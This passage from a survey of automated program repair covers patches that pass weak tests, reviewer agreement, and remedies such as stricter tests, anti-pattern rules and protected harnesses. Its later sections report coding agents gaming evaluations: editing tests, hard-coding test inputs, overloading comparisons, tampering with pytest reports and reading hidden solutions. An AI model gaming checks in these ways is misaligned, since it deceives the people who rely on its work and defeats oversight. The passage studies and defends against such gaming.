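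Reviewers next assign the patch to a form based on what it does, not how it looks. CodeStory's patch removes a check only when evaluation is off, so it is a guard and not a functionality deletion. Wang, Pradel and Liu, who do not sort patches by the kind of edit, call this one "regressive" because of the damage it does. Both descriptions are accurate, but converting a count of regressive patches into a count of guards requires rereading the patches.

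A patch can also belong to two of the usual forms. Martinez and colleagues describe a bug in a Java mathematics library, where a method that returns an array of random samples sometimes crashed while storing a sample. A deletion-only tool removed the statement that stores the sample, and a genetic tool replaced it with a statement that has no effect. With either patch, the method returns an array of empty entries, but the test passed because it checked only the array's length. A reviewer could classify both patches as deletions, because they stop the method from storing samples, or as weak-oracle cases, because the test didn't check the array's contents.

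### The 84 patches for Defects4J

Martinez and colleagues ran three tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J. Two of them, jGenProg and jKali, are Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and the third, Nopol, writes conditions. The tools found 84 test-passing patches for 47 of the bugs. For each patch, one researcher judged whether it was equivalent to the developers' fix and then presented the verdict to a colleague. If they disagreed or had doubts, they recorded the patch as unknown. Judging a patch took between a couple of minutes and several hours, and the whole job took more than ten working days.

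| | jGenProg | jKali | Nopol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Incorrect | 18 | 18 | 25 | 61 |
| Unknown | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| **Patches examined** | **27** | **22** | **35** | **84** |
| Incorrect, for a bug that jKali also patched | 17 | 18 | 9 | 44 |

Even if all 12 unknown patches were correct, 73% of the patches would still be wrong. The wrong patches mainly took two familiar forms, removing untested behaviour or fitting the test data.

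Martinez and colleagues did not count how many patches took each form, but the last row of the table, worked out from their results for individual patches, gives a rough indication. If jKali patched a bug, removing code was enough to pass its tests. jKali patched the bugs behind 17 of jGenProg's 18 wrong patches but only 9 of Nopol's 25, so many of Nopol's wrong patches probably did something that a simple deletion could not, such as fitting a condition to a value in the test. The indication is rough because jKali ran out of time on 20 bugs, and a tool can write a different kind of patch even where a deletion would have passed.

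jGenProg did better than its record on C programs would suggest. Four of its five correct patches were for bugs that neither of the other tools fixed. In one of these, a method called another method without passing on a function that it needed. jGenProg replaced the call with a complete one from elsewhere in the same class, which was exactly what the developers had done.

The labels are not entirely consistent. Martinez and colleagues gave the difficulty rating "expert" to eight patches they could not validate because they lacked knowledge of the subject, but they still marked four of them incorrect. They also did not measure how often independent reviewers would have reached the same verdicts.

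### How far reviewers agree

Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional developers for *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools, with five developers judging each patch. The developers saw the patch, the original fix, the source code and the failing tests, then answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the patch was semantically equivalent to the fix.

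All five reviewers gave the same verdict on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. At least a majority agreed on 187 patches, judging 152 incorrect and 35 correct.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most patches are wrong. Two people who each called 80% of patches wrong at random would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

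κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, two people who agreed on 90% of patches would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The developers' average kappa was also 0.69, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

Le and colleagues then compared the developers' verdicts with labels from the researchers who had built the repair tools. The two matched for 89% of the patches with a majority verdict. Agreement was lower for the patches that the researchers had labelled correct, which are the ones that count towards a tool's reported success rate. There were 43 of these, and the developers rejected 10.

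Automatic labelling missed many more errors. Le and colleagues used two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, to look for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. DiffTGen exposed 27 wrong patches and Randoop 31. Together they exposed 51 of the 152 that the developers had rejected, or about a third. Le and colleagues put the share at fewer than a fifth, which is about right for each tool alone. They recommend using generated tests to aid human review, not to replace it.

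They also treat failing a generated test as certain proof that a patch is wrong, which seems too strong. Martinez and colleagues could not decide whether jGenProg's patch for the Chart-3 bug was correct. In the later study, DiffTGen's tests and the developers both rejected what appears to be the same patch. But according to *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), two other tools also produced this patch, and analysts who had disagreed about it eventually agreed that it was correct.

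Reviewers also sometimes mark wrong patches as correct. Martinez and colleagues marked jGenProg's patch for Math-73 as correct and easy to judge, but Randoop found a test that a jGenProg patch for that bug failed, and the developers rejected that patch. If the two are the same patch, the table should have 10 correct patches instead of 11. A mislabelled Math-73 patch was also one reason why *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) had 27 undergraduates recheck 185 patches that tool builders had called correct.

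Wu and colleagues summarise a larger check in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled "correct". Closer inspection showed that 10 of the 16 were mislabelled and the other 6 were false alarms.

Some disagreements come from carelessness and others from different standards. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look at their patch again, without telling them that they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to match the majority. One who kept their answer had accepted Nopol's `escapeSingleQuote` patch, as Xuan and colleagues had, because its purpose seemed similar to that of the project's own fix.

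### When the developers' fix is too strict a standard

A patch that isn't equivalent to the developers' fix may still be correct. GenProg's openldap repair removed the loop that reads long request tags, whereas the developers removed only faulty assertions inside the loop. A strict reviewer would reject the patch for that difference, although it doesn't affect any tag that the protocol defines.

Le Goues and colleagues consider the standard too strict. They use this example and add that experienced developers also fix the same defect in different ways. They see value in explaining in writing what each patch does and why it is acceptable, as they did in their 2012 paper, but concede that this is more subjective and impractical for large evaluations. This approach can also be too lenient, since in that paper they accepted the `uniq` patch that makes the program treat every file as empty.

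Checking patches against a formal specification avoids relying on any particular fix. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues specified what each of the six IntroClass programs should accept and return, then used a tool to search for inputs on which a patched program broke those rules. They did this partly because they considered manual inspection unreliable, since the students who wrote the faulty programs had presumably inspected them too. The repair tools they tested were significantly more likely to accept a wrong patch than to produce a right one. This approach works for short exercises with exact answers, but few large projects have such specifications.

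### What reviewers found in agents' patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu studied 877 patches that three agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified and that passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Running every test file in the project showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something else.

To find further errors, the researchers built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It kept a test only if one patch passed it in all 20 runs and the other failed it at least once. It found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests.

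The researchers read 77 of the 260 patches and first classified how each differed from the developers' fix:

- In 36, the agent made the same change but implemented it differently.
- In 21, the agent changed some behaviour that the developers had left alone.
- In 16, the two patches had no change in common.
- In 4, the agent left out a change that the developers had made.

A difference is not necessarily an error, so they then judged each patch against the issue report, the code and the tests. They called 22 patches incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Of the incorrect patches, 11 were regressions like the `Point2D` one.

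Another six were partial fixes. In one, the machine-learning library scikit-learn crashed when a user gave a setting as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the patched version still raised an error for some fractions. Three patches contained unrelated harmful changes, including one that added the same item to a list twice. The last two contained plain coding mistakes, and one of these patches tried to catch an error type that the program had never defined.

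The 51 uncertain patches mostly concern details that the issue report did not specify. One issue was about a crash when saving a chart in the plotting library matplotlib. After the user reloads the chart, the developers' version still gives access to the canvas that displays it, but the agent's does not. The issue does not mention what should happen to the canvas.

The study's estimate that 11% of all the test-passing patches are wrong counts none of these uncertain cases as errors. Counting all of them as errors would raise the estimate to about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed.

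*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), a smaller study, shows how often stricter tests mislabel agents' patches. It covers 90 patches for the web framework Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A strengthened test suite had rejected 60 of them and accepted 30. Language models reviewed these labels, and the three researchers checked the results.

They overturned 8 of the 60 rejections. In seven, the new test required a detail of the official fix that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function. In the eighth, the test was broken. They also found that 3 of the 30 patches that had passed were wrong. Each failed on an input that no test used.

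Project maintainers may apply another standard. In March 2026, METR published a research note titled *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, as cited in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Maintainers can reject a working patch, for example because it is hard to read, so a rejection does not show that the patch is incorrect.

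The most detailed manual count from 2026 covers patches that models wrote without tools. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Defects4J bugs, along with some of the tests. Two reviewers classified a sample of 812 repairs (kappa = 0.82) and judged 590 of them faulty. Most of the faulty repairs failed the tests or did not compile, but about 16%, nearly 100, passed every test.

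Only 12 of the test-passing repairs were classified as code fitted to the failing test. One was for a method that copies a time series and crashed if the series was empty. The developers rewrote the copying, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a special case for an empty series and kept the old code for all other cases. A reviewer who cared only about behaviour would want an input on which the two fixes behave differently before rejecting this patch.

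The other test-passing errors fall into categories that also contain failing patches, such as changing the wrong part of the program or fixing only some of the affected cases. Cai and colleagues do not count the passing patches in each category separately.

Their categories also overlap with the older forms. In one bug, the developers widened a condition so that some code would run in more cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed the condition so that the code always ran. Cai and colleagues call this an incorrect boundary check. Kali could have made the code always run by forcing the branch to be taken, and Qi and colleagues would probably have counted that as a deletion.

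### The forms compared across tools

The table lists the available counts for three families of tools. A blank cell means that none of these studies gives a usable count, not that the form never occurs.

| Form of wrong patch | Genetic search | Condition synthesis | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the failing functionality | 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches (Qi and colleagues) | | |
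| Fits a condition or special case to the failing test | | | 12 of 590 faulty repairs (Cai and colleagues) |
| Gives wrong output that a weak check accepts | 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches (Qi and colleagues) | | |
| Crashes or misleads the test harness | 167 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches (Qi and colleagues) | | |
| Fixes only part of the bug | | 13 of 26 wrong Nopol patches (Yu and colleagues) | 6 of 22 wrong agent patches (Wang, Pradel and Liu); 52 of 590 faulty repairs (Cai and colleagues) |
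| Breaks behaviour that used to work | | 19 of 26 wrong Nopol patches (Yu and colleagues) | 11 of 22 wrong agent patches (Wang, Pradel and Liu) |

Six of the Nopol patches appear in both of the last two rows because they had both faults. The table leaves out how often language models exit early or edit tests, which was measured in experiments designed to provoke this behavior.

The proportions are based on different kinds of patch sets. Qi and colleagues' 110 patches include a few correct ones, while the 22 agent patches are all wrong. The 590 faulty repairs include hundreds that failed the tests, so dividing 12 by 590 understates how common special-casing was among the patches a repair tool would have accepted. Repeated patches can also distort the counts, as with GenProg's deletions. Cai and colleagues could count a repair more than once if the model had written several new tests to go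 with it.

How researchers look for wrong patches also affects which kinds they find. Wang, Pradel and Liu read only patches that PatchDiff had shown to behave differently from the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues counted only patches that their generated tests had exposed as wrong. Those tests reveal a regression more easily than an incomplete fix.

The same detection tool can give very different results across studies. DiffTGen exposed 18% of the wrong patches in Le and colleagues' study but 38% (143 of 381) in another study that Wu and colleagues discuss. The patches, labels and test settings all differed, so Wu and colleagues decline to combine such rates into a single figure.

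Another important difference is that GenProg and Nopol run the tests used to evaluate their patches, while agents on SWE-bench don't have access to those tests and so can hardly write special cases for their inputs. The absence of special-casing from Wang, Pradel and Liu's list is therefore weak evidence about what the same agents would do with visible tests.

### Whether newer tools make different errors

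Newer tools still seem to produce overfitted patches. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) cites a study of ten repair tools in which most patches overfitted, whether the tool used search, constraints or machine learning. Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate for agents is much lower, even counting every uncertain patch as wrong. But their agents worked on different bugs and never saw the tests, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the tools.

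The kinds of error appear to have changed. Deletions dominated GenProg's results, but they can make up only a modest share of agents' patches on SWE-bench. Agents more often add too much. In Wang, Pradel and Liu's sample, an extra change explained the difference in 21 patches and a missing change in 4, and faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. GenProg could only reuse code already in the program, so it had far fewer ways to make this mistake.

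Partial fixes predate language models. Half of the wrong Nopol patches that Yu and colleagues exposed were incomplete. Misread requirements are more specific to language models, because an agent on SWE-bench works from a written description instead of a failing test. The agent has to guess what the description leaves out, as with the matplotlib canvas, and a reviewer may not know the missing details either.

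Some of the newer errors are narrower versions of old ones. GenProg and similar tools removed libtiff's overflow check completely, whereas CodeStory disabled SymPy's check only when evaluation was off. The narrower error does less damage, but a reviewer who tries a few ordinary inputs is less likely to notice it.

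## What happens when each loophole is closed

Most of the wrong patches described so far have an obvious remedy. Developers can add the missing test, stop the tool from deleting code, check the output properly or block the program's access to the test files. That particular wrong patch then fails, but it is harder to predict whether the tool will find a correct patch, another wrong one or nothing. There are documented cases of all three.

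### Adding the missing tests

Weimer said in a 2013 talk that more tests give better repairs, citing nullhttpd and the sorting program. Qi and colleagues checked whether this held for GenProg's benchmark of 105 defects. Of GenProg's 414 published patches, 409 were wrong. After fixing the PHP harness and the libtiff and gmp test scripts, they repeated the runs that had produced the patches, using the same random seeds. They also added tests that exposed each plausible but wrong patch.

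The reruns produced 13 new patches, for one defect in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 passed the strengthened tests but were wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and this time it found no patches. GenProg's creators had reported fixes for 55 of the 105 defects, and of those 55, only the 2 with correct patches were left.

The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on whether GenProg can generate a correct patch. For nullhttpd it could, so a correct patch was still available when the POST test ruled out the bad one. For most of the 105 defects there was probably no correct patch to find, since GenProg can generate few of the correct patches in SPR's search space.

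Weimer's own slides contain a formula that covers both cases:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

Adding a sixth test helped for nullhttpd because the test suite was weaker than the repair technique. In the reruns, the technique was weaker, so better tests could only eliminate wrong patches, not lead to correct ones.

Qi and colleagues' second possible explanation is that GenProg's search is too inefficient to find correct patches even when they exist. The reruns can't exclude this, because each run tries a limited number of variants. The comparison with SPR doesn't settle it either, because it counts only correct patches that SPR can generate.

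Using more tests improved patches on the small student programs in IntroClass. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and RSRepair a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests, and made 62,240 repair attempts with each tool. Patches built from more tests passed more of the held-out tests, though the relationship was not strong. The median patch from either tool still passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

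When tested on the suite they were not built from, patches built from the instructor's tests did much better than patches built from the mostly machine-generated tests, even though the generated tests exercised every branch of a model solution.

### Forbidding the edits that delete functionality

Adding tests requires someone to know what the program should do. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, tried to do without that knowledge by forbidding suspicious edits outright. They read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the GenProg benchmark and looked for features that the wrong ones shared. GenProg's wrong patches most often deleted an `if` statement (28%), while SPR's most often inserted a condition that could never be true (39%). From 14 such features they derived seven rules. A tool that follows them may not:

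1. delete a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to a function with "error" in its name;
2. delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop;
3. delete the only statement in a block;
4. delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` depends on;
5. delete the statement that updates a loop's counter;
6. insert a `return`, `exit` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block;
7. add a condition that is always true or always false.

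On the greatest common divisor program, Rule 2 blocks the bad variant `gcd_2`, which drops the loop. The rules still allow the correct repair because it inserts `exit(0)` at the end of its block.

The rules work less well on the leap-year function. Rule 6 blocks `if (year == 1900) return 0;` at the top of the function, but it would also block the correct guard, which returns from the same place. The rules check the form of an edit but not whether its condition is correct.

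Tan and colleagues added the rules to SPR and to AE, an extension of GenProg, and tested both tools on at least 86 bugs. About half came from the GenProg benchmark and the rest from CoREBench, a collection of bugs in widely used C programs.

| | AE | AE with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Bugs with only wrong patches | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |

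The rules hardly changed the number of bugs that ended up with a wrong patch. When they blocked one wrong patch, the tool usually found another. This happened with all four of the lighttpd bugs that SPR patched. For one of these, SPR had written the equivalent of

```c
if (fields->size == 0 || 1) {     // was: fields->size == 0
```

which rule 7 forbids. With the rules in place, SPR returned a different wrong patch.

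SPR's extra correct patch was for a bug in PHP. The original SPR had inserted `if (type != 0) return;` just before a call that reports an error, so the error never appeared. Rule 6 blocked that patch, so SPR kept searching and found a correct one.

For one libtiff bug, SPR's original patch disabled a branch with a trivial condition. With the rules in place, SPR found no patch, because a correct fix has to change several statements and SPR can't write it. The older tools had deleted the overflow check for this bug, which reopened a known security hole, so finding no patch is clearly the better result.

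AE lost a correct patch because rule 2 forbids deleting an `if` statement, which is the right fix for the obsolete check in PHP. AE returned a wrong patch instead. Tan and colleagues argue that the rules are not too strict, because no valid repair existed in the few cases where the rules left the tool with no patch. That argument leaves out the PHP bug, where the tool returned a wrong patch rather than none. The rules would also forbid all three of Kali's correct patches, since each removes an `if` or forces a branch.

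By the same reasoning, rule 2 should have blocked the patch that removes Python's support for two-digit years. Yet the results list a correct Python patch for AE with the rules applied. AE may have achieved the same effect through an edit that the rules allow, which would show how easily a tool can get around a rule that restricts the form of a patch.

The wrong patches did become less harmful. On 19 bugs, AE deleted less code with the rules than without them, and it changed the same line as the developers on 14 more bugs. The rules also cut the number of candidates by 40% for AE and 28% for SPR, so the tools finished sooner. On CoREBench, SPR offered 87 patches without the rules and 54 with them. The 33 patches it no longer offered were all wrong, so developers had fewer bad suggestions to read.

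Tan and colleagues ran AE with the old libtiff scripts that check only the exit code, so some of its patches may give wrong output even on the tests.

A simpler remedy is to switch off deletion. Tan and colleagues tried this with AE on CoREBench, and the tool began inserting early `return` statements that skipped many lines of code. On five bugs, the version with the seven rules removed less functionality than the version without deletion, even though it could still delete some statements.

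A later study of Java programs, *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, added rules of this kind to a version of jGenProg. The number of test-passing patches for 14 bugs fell from 67 to 29, but this doesn't show whether the tool fixed more bugs.

### Generating tests to rule out fitted conditions

A guard fitted to the failing test goes undetected because few tests run the code around it. Test generators can produce thousands of tests that do, but each test needs an expected result. EvoSuite, a generator for Java, runs the program and records what it returns as the expected results, and some of these are wrong if the program needs repair.

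The faulty leap-year function treats every multiple of 4 as a leap year. A generated test for 1804 would correctly expect true and would reject the guard that returns false for all years below 1950. A generated test for 1800 would also expect true, which is wrong, because the expected value comes from the faulty function.

Yu and colleagues designed UnsatGuided to filter out the tests that copy the bug. It starts with the patch that Nopol builds from the developers' tests, then adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. If Nopol still finds a patch, the new test stays. If Nopol fails, or takes more than twice as long as it did the first time, UnsatGuided discards the test because it probably contradicts the developers' tests.

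In the leap-year example, UnsatGuided would discard a generated test expecting true for 1900 because it contradicts the developers' failing test. It would keep a test that wrongly expects true for 1800, because the guard `year == 1900` satisfies both that test and the developers' tests. A correct guard would then fail the 1800 test.

The method therefore helps more with regressions than with incomplete fixes. The recorded results are right for inputs that the original program handled correctly, so they can expose a regression, but they are wrong for every input that an incomplete fix fails to correct. Yu and colleagues argue that any method relying on such tests has this limit, however well it filters them.

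UnsatGuided was tested on the 42 Defects4J bugs that Nopol could patch, usually with 30 sets of generated tests per bug. Of the 19 patches with detectable regressions, it reduced the regressions in 16 and removed them completely in 6, but it made regressions worse for two other bugs. Of the 13 patches that were detectably incomplete, 2 improved, 2 got worse and 9 stayed the same.

Only one of the wrong patches became correct, the one for the method that looks for a sign change. Nopol's original guard, `fa * fb < 0.0`, had disabled an error check, but with 21 of the 30 sets of generated tests, Nopol wrote the correct guard, `fa * fb != 0.0`. The two patches that were already correct stayed correct. Yu and colleagues examined only one changed patch for each bug by hand, so they could have missed another bug whose patch became correct.

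The usual result was therefore a wrong patch that broke fewer things. UnsatGuided could also be slow, because it reruns Nopol for every generated test. For two bugs, it took more than 13 hours to process a single set of tests.

A language model can also get expected results from the written bug report. A test based on the report can specify the correct result for inputs that the program still handles wrongly. But the model may misread the report or write tests that cover too little. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when such tests guide a repair in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. They used two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

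With Claude, 229 of the initial patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. For the other 220 tasks, the researchers let the model revise the code or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests, which raised the overall overfitting rate to 25.5%.

In one of these tasks, Django displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes. The generated test checked one small dictionary. The model revised its patch until that dictionary displayed correctly, but the revised patch showed a blank placeholder for any value that JSON can't represent. The official test required the original value instead.

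Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test from the model during revision:

| What Claude received while revising | New patches that passed the generated test | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test and extra debugging information | 22 | 14 |
| A pass or fail result and the extra information | 18 | 13 |
| Only a pass or fail result | 14 | 8 |

Hiding the test made it harder to pass, but the patches that did pass were not much more reliable. The numbers are too small for the differences between the rows to mean much, though the result fits that of the IntroClass students, who also overfitted to tests they never saw.

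Revealing the benchmark's own tests only modestly increased the number of tasks that Claude solved, from 229 to 243. Of the 223 patches that passed the official tests after this change, 13 broke older tests. GenProg's reruns had much the same limit, because good tests don't enable a tool to write repairs that are beyond its ability.

### Questions to ask of a weak test

A weak oracle is easiest to fix before the repair tool starts. Weimer proposed three questions for anyone writing tests for program repair:

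- Can an empty program pass the test?
- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

Suppose a test for nullhttpd sends the malicious POST request and passes if the attacker's code does not run. An empty program passes because it exits before receiving the request. A server that crashes on startup or gets stuck in a loop also passes, because it never processes the request. A search could therefore satisfy this test by breaking the server in almost any way.

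The developer could extend the test to require that the server also answer an ordinary POST request with the right page after the attack. All three useless programs would then fail, and so would the patch that disables POST, which Weimer does not mention in the questions.

The questions only screen out programs that do nothing useful. Unlike any of the three, `gcd_2` can pass the test for gcd(0,55), so only a test with another input rejects it.

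After a developer strengthens a weak test, the outcome again depends on the tool. Qi and colleagues fixed the libtiff scripts and the PHP harness before their reruns, and GenProg found no correct patches for either program. When Tan and colleagues ran SPR with the same fixes, it found correct patches for eight PHP bugs and one libtiff bug. The comparison is not exact, because Qi and colleagues also ran GenProg against extra tests they had written. But SPR's results show that the stricter checks could be satisfied.

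### Protecting the tests

Interference with the harness calls for a different kind of remedy, because a better test is no use if the program can delete it. There are three common protections. Developers can make the tests and stored answers read-only. They can run the patched code in a separate process that sends its result to the checker as plain text. Or they can hide the tests from the agent. Each one stops some methods and not others:

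| Method | Read-only tests and answers | Separate process | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites a test | stopped | not stopped | stopped |
| The program deletes the stored answer as it runs | stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| The program exits before the comparison | not stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| The program returns an object that equals anything | not stopped | stopped | not stopped |
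| The agent special-cases a tested input | not stopped | not stopped | mostly stopped |

Running code in a separate process doesn't protect the stored answer if that process still uses the harness's user account. Hiding the tests prevents most special-casing, but not all, because an agent may guess a test input or find it in the bug report.

Zhong and colleagues tested two of these protections on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating. When they made the SWE-bench tests read-only and undid any changes to them before scoring, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because it had mostly been editing tests. Agents could still special-case inputs or overload comparison operators. The protections did little harm to agents' results on ordinary, solvable tasks.

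Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. The drop shows that hiding tests works as a barrier, but it is weak evidence about the agents' inclination to cheat. An altered test might require a wrong value such as 22, and an agent that can't see the test is unlikely to return 22 even if it is willing to cheat.

Another remedy is to let agents stop and flag a task for a person if they find an error in it. When Zhong and colleagues did this on tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Letting agents submit repeatedly raised the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38% on average, and the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

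According to Lin and colleagues, SWE-bench's official harness applies the finished patch in a clean container, an isolated copy of the system, and runs the tests there. This prevents anything the agent deleted or changed outside the patch from affecting the result, but the patch itself can still distort it. For example, if the patch includes a file that alters pytest's report, the clean container will contain that file too unless the harness removes it.

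The tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) go further by using two scorers. One is in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read and sometimes edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recalculates the score on data the agent can't reach. An agent can still tamper with the first scorer, but that won't raise the second score.

Hidden tests work only if the agent cannot reach them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) hides solutions or held-out tests on the agent's own machine in 89 terminal tasks and records whether the agent opens them. Each recorded access is genuine, but the benchmark can miss other kinds of cheating, so its rates are minimums.

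### What hidden tests find

When agents cannot access the hidden tests, those tests can reveal how much the visible ones missed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents were building programs rather than repairing them, but they worked towards visible tests as repair agents do. In a database task, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while the hidden tests combine them in one query. The specification requires these features to work both separately and together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

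Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its search. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on some tasks whose reference program had over 25,000. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

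One agent wrote a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers. This is special-casing, and hidden inputs expose it. Zhao and colleagues go too far, however, in calling the whole gap reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of them had tried to build the complete program and failed.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is more careful about calling a solution a cheat. It first checks the code for copied test values or fixed answers, rather than treating failed hidden tests as proof of reward hacking. A developer deciding whether to accept a patch doesn't need to know whether the agent cheated, since the patch is wrong either way, but the answer affects which remedy to try next. An agent that copied the answers may need better supervision, while one that tried and failed needs to be better at programming.
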